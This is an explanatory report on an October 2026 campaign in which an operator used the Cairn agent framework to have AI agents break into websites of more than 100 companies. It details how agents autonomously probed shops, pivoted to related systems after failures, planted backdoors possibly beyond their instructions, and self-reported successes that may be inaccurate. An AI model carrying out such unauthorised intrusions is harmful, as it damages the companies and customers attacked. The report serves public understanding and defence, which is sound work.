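# How Human and AI Agents Divided the Work in the October 2026 Hacking of More Than 100 Company Websites

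## What Reuters and NorForge reported, and how they could see it

In autumn 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the engine manufacturer Cummins and the home appliance company SharkNinja. An AI agent is a language model that is given a goal and a set of tools, then chooses and carries out its own next steps. It can keep working for hours, unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question.

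Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from two accounts published on 19 October 2026. One is a Reuters story by Raphael Satter (2026), *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. The other is *Inside Cairn* (2026), a research report by Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the cybersecurity company NorForge. Cairn is the program that coordinated the agents.

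The attacks began on 25 September. Around 2 October, Fagerland started finding the web pages from which hackers were running Cairn, and he watched the activity as it happened for roughly the next two weeks. Satter's count of attacked sites runs to late in the week before publication, so the two accounts together cover a little over three weeks. Satter does not explain how the starting date was determined, and he does not report that the campaign had ended.

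### Who established what

NorForge gave Reuters its report before publication, so the two accounts are not independent on most points. When Satter writes that the hacker did almost none of the work, he is relaying Fagerland's judgement. The claim that agents can now carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human help is also Fagerland's.

Fagerland did not name the victims in the NorForge report because the records he was reading also listed their weaknesses and passwords. Reuters went through the hacker's Cairn activity itself, worked out which companies the sites belonged to, and contacted them. Several confirmed an incident of some kind. Reuters thus added a second reading of the same records to the NorForge report, along with some confirmation from people who had never seen them.

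Later coverage adds little to this. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) is Satter's story under a slightly different headline, and the Swedish business site Realtid also based its article on Reuters, so the figures repeated across these outlets come from one investigation.

A month earlier, another company, Gambit Security, described a different campaign that is easy to confuse with this one. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, Eyal Sela (2026), reported on 22 September that a criminal was running AI agents against hundreds of online retailers, with Cairn as one of three programs. Both campaigns involved cheap break-ins, and their targets and software overlapped. Gambit reconstructed the earlier campaign, which went back to July, from a server where the attacker had stored tools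 and stolen data, and did not document the October one.

Gambit's report prompted the discovery. Fagerland read in it that criminals were using programs of this type, knew that such programs often come with a web page that users forget to lock, and went looking for unlocked pages. Satter mentions Gambit's case only as background and does not suggest that the same people ran both operations.

Two more cases have come out since. On 12 November, Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, described Chinese-speaking attackers who had used Cairn against at least 19 organisations. A week later, Jonathan Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, covered an Amazon investigation into attacks on universities in East Asia. The description "Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn" therefore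 no longer identifies a single campaign.

### What Cairn is

Cairn is open-source software, with public code that anyone can run, that coordinates AI agents working on the same problem. It does not supply the language models behind those agents. According to Satter, this campaign appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of that name, and Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic.

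The user starts and follows the work from a web page called the panel. Each task on the panel is a project, with a starting point and a goal that the user sets in advance. In this campaign, a project was typically an attack on one target site. The agents move from the starting point towards the goal in small steps. They write down what they have found and what they plan to try next in a record that every agent in the project can read. A human can also add hints to it. Fagerland calls the design "state-based", meaning that each step starts from the record's current contents rather than a script.

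Nothing in this is specific to hacking. News stories usually describe Cairn as a tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weak points before a criminal does. Fagerland thinks the label is "not entirely accurate" because, although people can use Cairn that way, its purpose is more general. Sela used the label himself in September, but by November he was telling Greig that Cairn is a general-purpose tool with "no internal structuring for cybersecurity", good at security exercises but also able to solve other problems. He added that this makes it less predictable than a purpose-built hacking tool.

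As Sela describes it, Cairn organises the work but does not specify how to attack anything, so the agents and whoever instructs them choose the method.

Cairn's author, who goes by le1xia0 on social media, made a similar point in a post on X that Satter quotes. The post called Cairn a new type of architecture for multiple agents that "was not designed for hacking attacks", and said that any harmful use was unintended. Le1xia0 acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. The claim about the design agrees with what Fagerland and Sela found, but it is a modest defence, because a tool that can be used for any goal can be used for hacking, and Satter describes Cairn as popular with hackers.

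Satter's story contains no statement from Anthropic or DeepSeek, and a news search turns up no comment on the campaign from either company. A model provider may be able to see which accounts sent the requests and which requests its model refused, but nobody has published this information. Even the identification of the models is still based on what the campaign "appeared" to be using.

### What an open panel shows

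Cairn users can put the panel behind a login, but many had not, so anyone who reached the page could read it. Over a few days Fagerland found numerous panels, and new ones appeared as he looked. Some were locked, others were empty, and some looked like demonstrations or the work of legitimate security firms, which had left their clients' weaknesses publicly visible. Of the rest, he judged more than 20 likely to be malicious and linked 14 of those to this campaign.

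Such a page is unusually good evidence. Investigators of a break-in normally start from the victim's side, with server logs and whatever files the intruder left behind, and they have to guess at the intentions. An open panel gives the attacker's side while the attack is still going on. It lists the projects, finished and unfinished. For each one a reader can see:

- the task as the agents received it
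- what the agents found, and what they decided to try next
- any hints that a human added along the way
- a diagram of the paths from starting point to goal, dead ends included
- whether the project reached its goal

The panels often also held account passwords and access keys belonging to the targets. On one panel, the operator had pasted in a login with full administrator rights to a server used to collect stolen data. Fagerland therefore blacked out much of what he published and withheld the panels' addresses until someone could take the panels down.

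Amazon's investigators had similar access in their own case. Greig reports that on 10 September they found a Cairn server open to the public and could read its history, including the operator's earlier prompts. The prompts were in Simplified Chinese, and the clock was set to China Standard Time.

The evidence has limits, and some of them bear directly on the question of who did the work.

The agents write most of the record, including whether a project met its goal, and language models sometimes report success they have not had. Sela faced the same problem with Gambit's material. He warned that "AI claims and reporting may turn out to be inaccurate", and relied on them only because he had confirmed a substantial part by other means. Satter also attributes such a claim to the agents, writing that in the most impressive break-in they "reported" having tricked the server into running their commands.

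The panel also shows only what happens in Cairn. An operator may use other software to choose targets, test instructions or exploit a break-in, and that activity may not appear on the panel. In Gambit's case, Cairn was one of three programs, so anyone who saw only its panel would have missed much of the campaign. Projects can also be deleted. Of the 105 that Gambit counted over six days in September, 57 had been deleted before its analysts could examine them.

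It is even harder to see what happened after the break-ins. Fagerland believes the aim was persistent access to shops and their payment systems, a way back in that the operator could use to make money later. Any such profit may well fall outside the weeks he was watching. Reuters could not determine how much data the intruders took.

The same caution applies to Fagerland's figure for the cost of the campaign, which is an estimate. Neither he nor Satter cites an invoice. Model providers bill the account holder by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one.

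Finally, the evidence covers only operators who left their panels open. All the malicious panels Fagerland found seemed to be run for money, and he saw no obvious sign of hackers working for a state. He guessed that state hackers know how to secure a dashboard, so he did not conclude that states avoid such tools. The October campaign may be typical of how criminals use AI agents, or only of how careless criminals use them, and open panels alone cannot show which.

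### One hacker or several

Satter writes of "one hacker" throughout. Fagerland's report is less definite about whether the hacker was one person. He sorts what he saw into numbered activity clusters, which are sets of panels linked by their contents. The Chinese-language cluster behind this campaign is AIA0001, with "AIA" standing for "AI Activity". He calls it both "this actor" and "this group", and in the security trade an "actor" can be a person, a gang or a government office.

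Fagerland's grouping of the panels is a judgement based on their targets, their language and the wording of their instructions. He is highly confident that the cluster is malicious, but says only that the 14 panels are "likely" to belong together. Nothing that Satter or Fagerland describes seeing on the panels shows how many people were behind them. One person may be the natural guess, given how little typing the work seems to have needed, but two people sharing a set of instructions might look much the same from outside. "Operator" is the safer word, as long as it is taken to mean one human or possibly more.

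Other outlets made small changes that go beyond the evidence. Johan Colliander (2026) called the hacker "ensam" (Swedish for "alone") in the Realtid article *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*. Tom's Hardware called the Chinese-speaking hacker Chinese in its headline, *A Chinese hacker used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites*. Instructions in Chinese show what language the operator writes in, but not the operator's nationality or location, and neither Satter nor Fagerland names the operator.

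## What the human operator decided and prepared

In Satter's account, the operator left the hacking itself to the agents. Before any agent could start, someone had to choose what kind of site to attack, get a list of such sites, decide what would count as success, put that into words, install Cairn on servers and arrange access to language models.

The evidence for these steps varies in strength. In the table below, "observed" means Fagerland or Reuters found it in the records on the open panels. "Assessed" means it is NorForge's judgement based on those records. "Implied" means nobody has reported seeing it, but the campaign could hardly have run without it.

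| The human's part | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Choosing online shops in four countries | Observed |
| Assembling the list of sites | Implied |
| Checking the sites with software | Observed, but only as a statement in the task text |
| Feeding the tasks into Cairn automatically | Assessed |
| Setting the goal | Observed |
| Writing the instruction | The text is observed, its author implied |
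| Running the panels | The panels are observed, the common operator assessed |
| Paying for the models | Implied |
| Aiming at later profit | Assessed |

### Choosing the shops

Fagerland reproduces a task that the Chinese-language cluster, AIA0001, gave its agents, and calls it "quite typical". The task describes the targets as real online shops in the campaign's four countries, gives a range for their traffic, and states that software has already confirmed that they are working shops, before it sets out the objective.

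The record therefore shows that the operator wanted functioning shops of a certain size in four countries. Neither Fagerland nor Satter explains why the operator chose those four. The attacks were not spread evenly among them, since Fagerland writes that most of the targets were in the United States, Japan and Australia.

The best-known victims fit the description loosely. Satter reports that SharkNinja told Reuters the breached site was a standalone one carrying only product support information, and that Cummins said it was investigating a possible attack on a site that an outside vendor runs for it. Customers do not order things on a product support site. Perhaps the check let through some sites that were not shops, in which case the site was on the operator's list, or perhaps the agents began at a company's shop and found another of its sites. The published accounts do not settle whether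 the operator or an agent picked the victim.

### The list, and the software that checked it

Nobody has reported where the more than 1,200 targets came from. The operator may have bought a list, copied one, or collected the addresses with a program.

More is known about how the sites were checked. To find out whether a site was a working shop, a person would open it, put something in the basket and see whether the checkout would take an order. At three minutes a site, 1,200 sites would take 60 hours. An ordinary program can do the same job by repeating fixed steps on every site, and shops use such programs to test their own checkouts. The program needs no language model, and it is not an agent in the sense used here because it does not choose its next step.

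Conventional software also did some of the work in the campaign, which is usually described as split between a hacker and AI agents. The operator would otherwise have had to do the software's share, so some of the labour saved was not due to AI agents. Criminals were using scripts to search the web for targets long before language models were useful to them.

The check probably also saved money. Projects that met their goal ran for just under 23 hours on average, and agents attacking an abandoned shop or a placeholder page could have wasted many hours of paid model time.

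NorForge's report shows a task that mentions the check, but the report does not describe the checking software or its results. The panels therefore show only what the agents were told about the sites, which may be false. The operator had no obvious reason to lie here, but some operators do give agents false assurances, such as that an attack is authorised, so these statements are weaker evidence than they look.

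### Feeding the tasks into Cairn

Fagerland also thinks that most of the tasks were entered by a program rather than typed in by a human. He writes that the actor "appears to use extensive automation in its task feeding pipeline", which would mean that a program took sites from the list, created projects for them in Cairn and filled in the text. His example is the typical task.

Satter's count of more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks is compatible with a program having submitted the text, but does not prove it. That is somewhat over 50 sites a day, and a patient person could paste the same text into a form that often. The stock wording and the mention of a software check are better evidence, because someone who has already automated the checking has an obvious reason to automate the submissions too. But Fagerland does not report having seen such a program, which would run outside Cairn.

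If he is right, the operator could have left the campaign alone for days while new attacks kept starting. Otherwise, someone spent about an hour a day on clerical work, though that would not be hacking in the usual sense either.

Fagerland counted more than 1,100 projects on 14 panels, and someone or something had to start each of them. Fadda (2026), in *Dentro Cairn*, an article on the Italian security blog (in)sicurezza digitale, simplifies this by writing that no human was materially guiding the attack once the operator had pressed "enter", which suggests a single start.

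### The goal

The goal of a Cairn project gives the agents a direction and also determines when they can stop.

The operator directed the agents to find exploitable access to shopping sites, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). A project could therefore succeed without any theft, because the agents had done what the operator asked once they had a usable way in. What to do with that access was a separate decision.

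Other people were running Cairn at the same time, and much of the difference between the operations lies in what each human asked for. EconoTimes describes a separate operation whose English-language instructions called for stealing cryptocurrency and card data. Satter writes that one of the other hackers Fagerland watched stole a trove of credit card data, and that another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

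The operator's choice of goal also affects reported success rates. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports NorForge's warning that the groups it studied defined a completed operation differently. Their success rates are therefore hard to compare. An operator who asks only for access will record more successes than one who asks for money, even if their agents are equally good.

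### The instruction

Satter reports that the operator's instructions outlined preferred intrusion tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. A Chinese character is often a whole word, so 100 of them come to roughly 60 or 70 English words, or a short paragraph. That is very little instruction for a campaign of this size.

As Satter words it, the count refers to the tactics. The typical task also included a description of the sites and an objective, so the full text an agent received may have been somewhat longer.

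The operator's written instructions fall between two more familiar ways of giving orders, a bare order to break in and step-by-step direction. With a bare order, the human names the target and the desired result, and the agents decide which lines of attack to consider. With step-by-step direction, the human gives the agent one task, reads the result, and then decides on the next. This second approach requires the human to supply most of the skill and be present throughout.

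A sketch of preferred tactics gives the agents more guidance than a bare order. It contains the operator's view of which general approaches tend to work against sites of this kind, but no instructions for any particular site.

The instruction could not have been much more specific if the operator used roughly the same text for more than a thousand sites, as Fagerland's word "typical" suggests. It could not include details that applied to only one site, such as which software a shop ran, where its weak point was, or what to do when the first attempt failed. The agents had to find those out, unless a human added them later as hints.

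The instruction is less clear evidence of the operator's own ability. The operator's preferred tactics suggest some knowledge of how websites get hacked. But the operator could easily have copied the 60 or 70 words from someone else or asked a chatbot to write them. An expert saving effort might have produced the same text as a beginner with a good template.

### The panels and the models

The panels are the only part of the operator's equipment that outsiders have described in any detail. Fagerland writes that the cluster currently seems to prefer one hosting company for them. Hosting companies have many customers, so a shared host alone would be weak evidence of a shared operator, but Fagerland also had the panels' contents as evidence. Neither he nor Satter explains why the operator needed 14 panels.

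Some of the panels Fagerland found came online during his search, so the operator may still have been setting up panels after the attacks began. Fagerland does not say how many of these belonged to AIA0001, or whether a person or a script installed them.

Fagerland found the login for the stolen-data server on an open panel, but he does not say which cluster the panel belonged to, so it is unclear whether the server was part of this operator's equipment.

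The operator's one clear mistake was leaving the panels unlocked, which let Fagerland watch. As far as anyone knows, this was a human oversight and the agents had no part in it. Radar Digital notes that some of the malicious panels he found stayed reachable during the investigation, and that taking them down depends on the companies that host them.

The operator also had to choose language models, but the evidence for which ones is weaker than the news stories suggest. It comes from the names of the workers, the processes that carry out steps for Cairn. According to Fadda, one name combines Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, and another suggests that DeepSeek was reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Fadda adds that Fagerland regards the names as clues to which model did what, not as proof.

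The first of those names affects how to read Satter's phrase about a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Claude Code is an Anthropic program that gives a model tools and runs it step by step, and users can connect it to other companies' models. If the name is accurate, the operator was using Claude Code, or something compatible with it, to run a Chinese model. Anthropic's models might then have had no part in those tasks, and Anthropic might have had no requests to refuse.

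Payment for the AI use is only implied. The panels showed no token totals, as EconoTimes points out, and they did not show whose account was charged. It may have been the operator's or someone else's, since criminals do run up bills on stolen access keys.

### What the operator wanted

Fagerland thinks the operator wanted persistent access in order to profit from it later. EconoTimes reports that the instructions on the dashboards directed the agents to find access, but that the plan to profit from it is NorForge's interpretation.

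The interpretation is reasonable. The operator took some trouble to select shops that could take orders, and such shops also handle payments. Radar Digital reports that in some of the cases NorForge documented, the agents installed a backdoor on the server, which would be of little use to someone who never meant to return. Someone who only wanted to test Cairn would also have had little need to attack real companies, or as many as a hundred.

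But "later profit" covers several different plans. The operator might have meant to steal customers' card numbers at the checkout, demand money from the shops, or sell the access to other criminals. The instruction would look the same in each case, so we can't tell from it which plan the operator had in mind.

Summaries that cover several hackers at once tend to blur the difference between what each one did and what each may have planned. In *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, a report for the trade publication SecurityWeek, Arghire (2026) writes that at least three actors had been abusing Cairn for persistent access and financial theft. That fairly describes the group. In AIA0001's case, the access is documented, but the operator may have been still planning the theft.

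### What is not known about the human's part

The largest gap in what is known concerns the preparation. Nobody has established who built the target list, who wrote the program that checked the sites, or who wrote the one that appears to have fed the tasks into Cairn. If the operator wrote these tools for this campaign, the operator did much more than type 100 characters. If the tools were ready-made, the operator may have done even less than Satter's account suggests.

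There is no figure for how much time the operator spent. The preparation could have taken an afternoon or several months. It is also unclear how closely anyone followed the attacks once they were running, because reading the panel without adding a hint leaves no record.

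## What the agents did between the instruction and the break-in

Once a project had a target and a goal, the agents took over. They chose something to try, tried it, wrote down the result and chose again. Nearly all of the hacking happened in this cycle.

### How the cycle works

Fagerland describes agents working from a project's starting point toward its goal in repeated rounds of intents and facts. An intent is an agent's plan for its next step. The agent acts on it and posts what it learns on the project's shared board as a fact, which other agents on the project can build on. A human's entries on the board are called hints.

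The same cycle would work for tracing a lost parcel. Suppose a shop in Leeds sends a parcel to a customer in Bristol and it never arrives. Someone at the shop opens a project, and two agents start work with access to the courier's records and an email account. The project might fill up like this:

| Entry | Kind | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel left Leeds on Monday and had not arrived by Friday | Starting point | Human |
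| Find out where the parcel is now | Goal | Human |
| Look up the tracking record | Intent | Agent A |
| The last scan was at the Birmingham depot on Tuesday night | Fact | Agent A |
| Ask Birmingham whether it still has the parcel | Intent | Agent A |
| Find out which vans left Birmingham that night | Intent | Agent B |
| Birmingham does not have the parcel | Fact | Agent A |
| One van went to Bristol and one to Cardiff | Fact | Agent B |
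| Ask the Bristol depot | Intent | Agent B |
| Bristol never received the parcel | Fact | Agent B |
| The customer used to live in Cardiff | Hint | Human |
| Ask the Cardiff depot | Intent | Agent A |
| The parcel is in Cardiff, with the old address on the label | Fact | Agent A |

The human wrote three of the thirteen entries, two of them before the work began. Nobody told the agents to start with the tracking record or to ask about vans.

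Asking the Birmingham and Bristol depots didn't find the parcel, but it narrowed the search. Both failures are on the board, so neither agent will ask those depots again. Agent A could ask Cardiff because Agent B had found out about the second van, although the agents never messaged each other.

It is hard to say how much the hint mattered, because Cardiff was the only obvious place left and an agent might well have asked there next anyway. Someone reading the project afterwards would see the hint followed by a success, but could not be sure the hint caused it. Measuring the human's share of a real attack from a Cairn panel is hard for the same reason.

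### Why the agents share a board

Computer scientists call this kind of shared record a blackboard. The idea goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system from around 1980, in which separate parts of the program posted partial guesses about a speaker's words and built on each other's. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review that compares older AI designs with current ones, the method suits problems where nobody can predict which expertise will be useful next. Breaking into an unfamiliar website is that kind of problem, because what is worth trying next depends on the result of the last attempt.

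A board also does some of a team leader's work. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) gives a harmless example from the consultancy Thoughtworks, where ten engineers used AI agents to build a system for handling airline disruptions in four days. The agents kept their work plans alongside the code and updated them as they went. When one agent marked a task as in progress, another would leave it alone. Once the task was finished, the second agent could read notes on how the first had done it.

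The engineers had not planned any of this, but they began to use it once they noticed. Later, for unrelated reasons, they had the agents share their work less often, and the agents no longer got steady updates. Edwards-Alexander was not convinced that the team could reliably reproduce the behaviour.

The board is part of Cairn's design, so coordination does not depend on luck. An operator running many attacks at once does not have to pass one agent's results to the next or remember which ideas have failed, as someone on a human team would.

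Fagerland describes the board as internal to a project, so agents attacking one shop could not use it to learn from an attack on another. If a method worked well on earlier shops, someone or something outside those projects would have had to pass it on to later ones, perhaps by changing the instruction. It is not known whether the operator ever did this.

It is also unclear who or what decides which agent works next. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a system in which a separate language model reads the board and picks the agents for each round. Another agent looks for errors in what the others have written, and another judges whether the board holds enough for a final answer. Fagerland's short description of Cairn's cycle includes none of these roles. Ordinary code in Cairn may make some of the choices that people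 credit to the agents, such as which intent to take up first when there are several.

### Where a human could step in

Hints are the only way Fagerland describes for a human to influence a project after it has started. They can be slight, like the remark about Cardiff, or so frequent and detailed that the human is directing the attack and the agents are only carrying it out. Cairn allows both, so we can't tell how much a human helped just from knowing that an attack ran on Cairn.

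Published accounts suggest that the operator helped very little once the attacks were under way. Satter reports that the agents spent hours "autonomously probing and breaking into targeted sites". The Verge wrote that they "mostly operated on their own", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja* (2026). "Mostly" means the operator may have given some hints, but Satter does not say how many.

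### The division of labour, stage by stage

This section divides an attack into stages for convenience, though Fagerland's description of Cairn does not give them a fixed order. Agents can go back to investigating a site after failing to get in, and several agents may be at different stages at once. The table shows who decided what.

| Stage | What the agents decided | What the human had already fixed | Source |
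|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the site | What to examine and what to record | The kind of site, with a general description | Fagerland |
| Looking for weaknesses | Where to look and which findings to pursue | A short outline of preferred tactics | Satter |
| Trying to get in | Which finding to act on, and how | The goal | Fagerland, Satter |
| Changing course after failure | When to drop a path and what to try instead | Nothing reported for any particular site | Fagerland, Satter |
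| Leaving persistent access | Possibly whether to do it, and how | Possibly an instruction to do it | Fagerland, Radar Digital |

**Investigating the site.** The stock task did not specify what software any one shop ran, so the agents had to find that out themselves. Their findings became facts on the board.

A conventional scanning program can do some of this work by running a fixed list of tests against each site and printing the results. A person then has to read the results, work out which matter and choose what to do about them. In a Cairn project the agents do that part too, and can repeat it whenever a new fact appears.

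The operator probably influenced the search for weaknesses more than any other stage, because the short instruction was about tactics. But the instruction seems to have expressed preferences rather than requirements, and Satter does not say whether the tactics that worked were the ones the operator had sketched. If they were, the operator deserves more of the credit for the break-ins than the instruction's length suggests. The instruction may have made little difference if the agents usually got in some other way.

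Comparing attacks with and without the outline would help settle this, but few such comparisons may be possible because the operator seems to have used much the same text throughout.

**Trying to get in.** An agent that suspects a weakness has to test it against the live site. The planned test is an intent, and its outcome is a fact, whether or not the attempt works. Fagerland describes no point in the cycle where an agent must wait for a human to approve its next action. Professional testers usually agree with the client beforehand on the risks they may take with a working site. The shops in this campaign had made no such agreement, so any restraint would have had to come from the operator's instruction or from the models.

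At this stage, the human mainly contributed the goal, which was usable access. A weakness that only let the agents read an unimportant page would be worth recording, but it would not meet that goal.

Many attempts against any one site failed, and the agents changed course when they did. Fagerland published a diagram of a project aimed at a major US online retailer and notes that some of its paths failed, although the project reached its goal.

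The operator seems to have contributed least at this stage, since the stock instruction could not cover failures at a particular shop. Unless a human added a hint, the agents had to notice when an approach was failing and find another, and keep doing so for hours. Agents can continue for as long as someone pays for the tokens, whereas a person working by hand gets tired or bored, or decides that the next shop will be easier.

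**Leaving persistent access.** According to Fagerland, the malicious panels showed hackers establishing persistent access, among other things. The record of the project against the US retailer says the goal was marked as met because a backdoor had been planted on the site, which fits the backdoors that Radar Digital reported.

This evidence is weaker for the October campaign in particular, and it does not show that the agents left a backdoor at each of the more than 100 companies. Fagerland's general statement covers all of the malicious panels, and he does not say in his caption for the retailer's diagram which cluster the project belonged to. For AIA0001, he writes only that the aim "seems to be" persistent access.

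It is also unclear whether the operator or the agents decided to leave a backdoor. The operator may have asked for a lasting way in, or only for access, in which case the agents may have left a backdoor as a convenient way to show they had it. That would mean the agents chose to make the break-in more serious than the instruction required. Publishing a project's full goal alongside the agents' entries could settle the question for that project, but it could also help other criminals.

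### The company whose main site held

Satter describes in detail how the agents broke into one big, unnamed company. They examined its main public application and found no weakness they could use. They then searched for other systems connected with the company, found one they could reach, and identified a subtle weakness in it. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had got in.

After the initial failure with the main application, the agents made the important decision to look for another way into the larger organisation, rather than keep trying the application or give up on the company. In Cairn's terms, the lack of a weakness in the application was a fact, and the search for related systems was an intent that followed from it.

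This widened the attack beyond the system where it had started. That would be a serious step in an authorised test, where testers may attack only the systems the client has agreed to, but an operator who wants access by any route has no reason to object. Satter attributes the move to the agents but does not say whether the operator's preferred tactics included looking for related systems. If they did, the agents were following a general suggestion, and their own contribution was to recognise when it applied and find the right system.

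The case also shows that agents in this campaign sometimes moved from one of a company's systems to another. That makes it more plausible that they reached SharkNinja's product support site from one of the company's shops, although nothing published shows that they did.

Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades, told Reuters that it is "not straightforward to come up with solutions like that". He added, "It's not script kiddie stuff." A script kiddie is someone who runs attack tools written by other people without understanding how they work. They can do a lot of damage to sites with well-known weaknesses, but are stuck when the tool finds nothing.

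Fagerland's remark is about coming up with the solution, which would be the hardest part of the case for a ready-made tool. The agents had to treat a failed search as a reason to look elsewhere, recognise that a less obvious system was worth the effort, understand it well enough to see what was wrong with it, and keep adjusting their attempts when the early ones failed. A competent human hacker could do each of these things, but Fagerland was impressed that the agents combined them against a target that nobody had analysed for them.

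Most of the break-ins may have needed much less ingenuity than this one. Satter presumably picked it because it was striking, and says only that "some of the techniques" impressed Fagerland. The report of success also comes from the agents, and outsiders can't match it to any victim's statement because Satter does not name the company. The search is better supported than the result, since the agents' entries would show them changing direction even if they were wrong about having got in.

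Satter doesn't mention any hints from a human. If there were none, all the operator did for this break-in was choose the target, set the goal and write a short general instruction, before the agents ran into the difficulty that makes the case interesting.

### Which models did the work

Satter reports that the campaign "appeared to be using" a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Which model did what is not public. The worker names that Fadda described are weak evidence, because whoever set up a worker could have given it any name or kept the old name after switching models.

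The word "mixture" could describe several arrangements. The operator might have used a cheap model for routine steps and a more capable one when the agents got stuck, or different models on different panels. DeepSeek models may also have done everything, with Claude Code supplying only the tools.

The shared board makes it even harder to credit a break-in to one model, because one model may discover a fact that another uses an hour later to get in. At the unnamed company, one model may have found the related system and another the weakness, or a single model may have done both. The case is therefore poor evidence about what DeepSeek's or Anthropic's models can do by themselves.

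In Han and Zhang's experiments, the results varied with the choice of model even though the board stayed the same. They tested their system on 500 mathematics problems with two older models, Llama and Qwen. The system solved 78.6% of the problems when every agent used Qwen, 58.4% when every agent used Llama, and 72.8% when it assigned the two models to agents at random. Llama did better than 58.4% when it reasoned through the problems step by step without the board.

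The experiment used mathematics problems, not live websites, and both models are far weaker than those available in October 2026. But it gives some reason to doubt that the agents' skill came from Cairn itself. A shared board can help capable agents combine their work, but it can't make up for a model that keeps getting the steps wrong. Cairn kept the work organised, while the ability to understand an unfamiliar system and think of a way in came mainly from the models.

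### Where the reported work ends

The published account describes the agents' work only up to gaining access, which was the goal the operator had set. Taking card numbers or demanding money would have needed a new goal.

No one has established that the access was used later. Deere told Reuters that it had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed", and SharkNinja said it had contained the threat. Both statements cover only the companies' own systems, so they do not rule out theft elsewhere.

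## How many sites, how long, how much money, and what was verified

Reuters counted websites and companies, while NorForge counted projects, timed the successful ones and estimated their cost. News stories often put these numbers side by side, although they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,200 | Websites the agents tried to break into | Satter |
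| More than 100 | Companies whose websites the agents breached | Satter |
| More than 1,100 | Projects on 14 panels | Fagerland |
| About 10% | Share of projects that succeeded | NorForge's estimate, in Radar Digital |
| Just under 23 hours | Average length of a successful project | NorForge's calculation, in EconoTimes |
| About $5 | Model cost per project, failures included | NorForge's estimate, in Radar Digital |
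| About $50 | Model cost per success | Fagerland's estimate, in Claims Journal |
| About $5,000 | Model cost of the whole campaign | Fagerland's estimate, in Claims Journal |

### Sites, projects and companies

Reuters's number of sites is higher than NorForge's number of projects, though there should be at least as many projects as sites if every attack had its own project. The two numbers may still be consistent. Both are minimums, and at more than 50 new sites a day, counts taken two days apart could differ by 100. Some projects may also have covered several sites, since the typical task describes its targets in the plural.

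If the October operator retried some targets, however, 1,100 projects would mean fewer than 1,100 different targets. Mirko Zorz's November article describes a different Cairn campaign, with 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, investigated that campaign and thinks the attackers switched to a stronger model to retry targets that had withstood a weaker one.

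Companies are a third unit. One company can own several websites, so "more than 100 companies" could mean a larger number of breached sites. Dividing 100 companies by 1,200 sites gives about 8%, but this isn't quite a success rate because it mixes two units.

### What the 10% covers

Ten percent of 1,100 projects is 110, which fits Reuters's "more than 100 companies." But Fagerland and Reuters were reading the same panels, so both numbers may rest largely on the same projects marked as complete, and one can't be used to confirm the other.

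Radar Digital gives the 23-hour average for the main group NorForge studied but does not say whether the 10% figure is for that group or for all of them. Applying the 10% figure to this campaign is therefore an assumption, but a fairly safe one, because Fagerland calls AIA0001 by far the most active group, so its projects would dominate any overall average.

The other 90% fell short for different reasons. According to Mirko Zorz, a Cairn project runs until the model determines that it has met the goal, the model runs out of options, or the operator stops it. Some projects were probably still running when NorForge counted them. A shop whose project ended without success may have been secure, or the agents may not have had enough time.

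In the Unit 42 case, the attackers got access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations, a rate of up to 53%. They had far fewer targets than the October attackers, and somebody had already put network addresses and shared passwords in the task for at least one of them, a supplier of semiconductor equipment. The October agents got a generic description of online shops. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the agents in the Unit 42 case were five times as good.

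### How long a break-in took

Satter writes that successful intrusions "typically took around 23 hours". EconoTimes calls the figure an average, which may not be typical. If nine intrusions took 10 hours each and a tenth took 140, the average would be 23 hours, though none took close to 23 hours. Neither account gives the spread. In the Unit 42 case, operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

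Most of those hours may have been spent on failed attempts. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an example from Amazon's investigation of attacks on East Asian universities. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on a single exposed service without getting in, then more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, also without success. They then turned to medical imaging software and went from mapping how it worked to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

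That was a different operator with different targets, so the proportions may not carry over. But it shows why a project's length is a poor measure of how hard the final break-in was, since the agents may have spent most of that time finding the right place to look.

The average also leaves out the failed projects, about nine-tenths of the total. How long they ran matters a good deal for the question of supervision, discussed below.

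### What it cost

Fagerland's estimate of $50 per success follows from two smaller ones. Radar Digital reports that NorForge put the average cost at about $5 per project, including projects that failed or were interrupted. If one project in ten succeeds, the operator pays for ten projects to get one success:

$5 ÷ 0.10 = $50

The total can be calculated the same way. 1,100 projects at $5 each would cost $5,500, and 100 successes at $50 each would cost $5,000. The $500 difference could be due to rounding.

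The figures agree because they depend on each other, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right. The $5 figure is the weak point because the panels showed no token totals, and NorForge acknowledged considerable uncertainty as a result. An outsider can see how many steps a project took and how long the entries are, but has to guess how much text the models read and wrote. The price of that text also depends on the model, and nobody has established which model did what.

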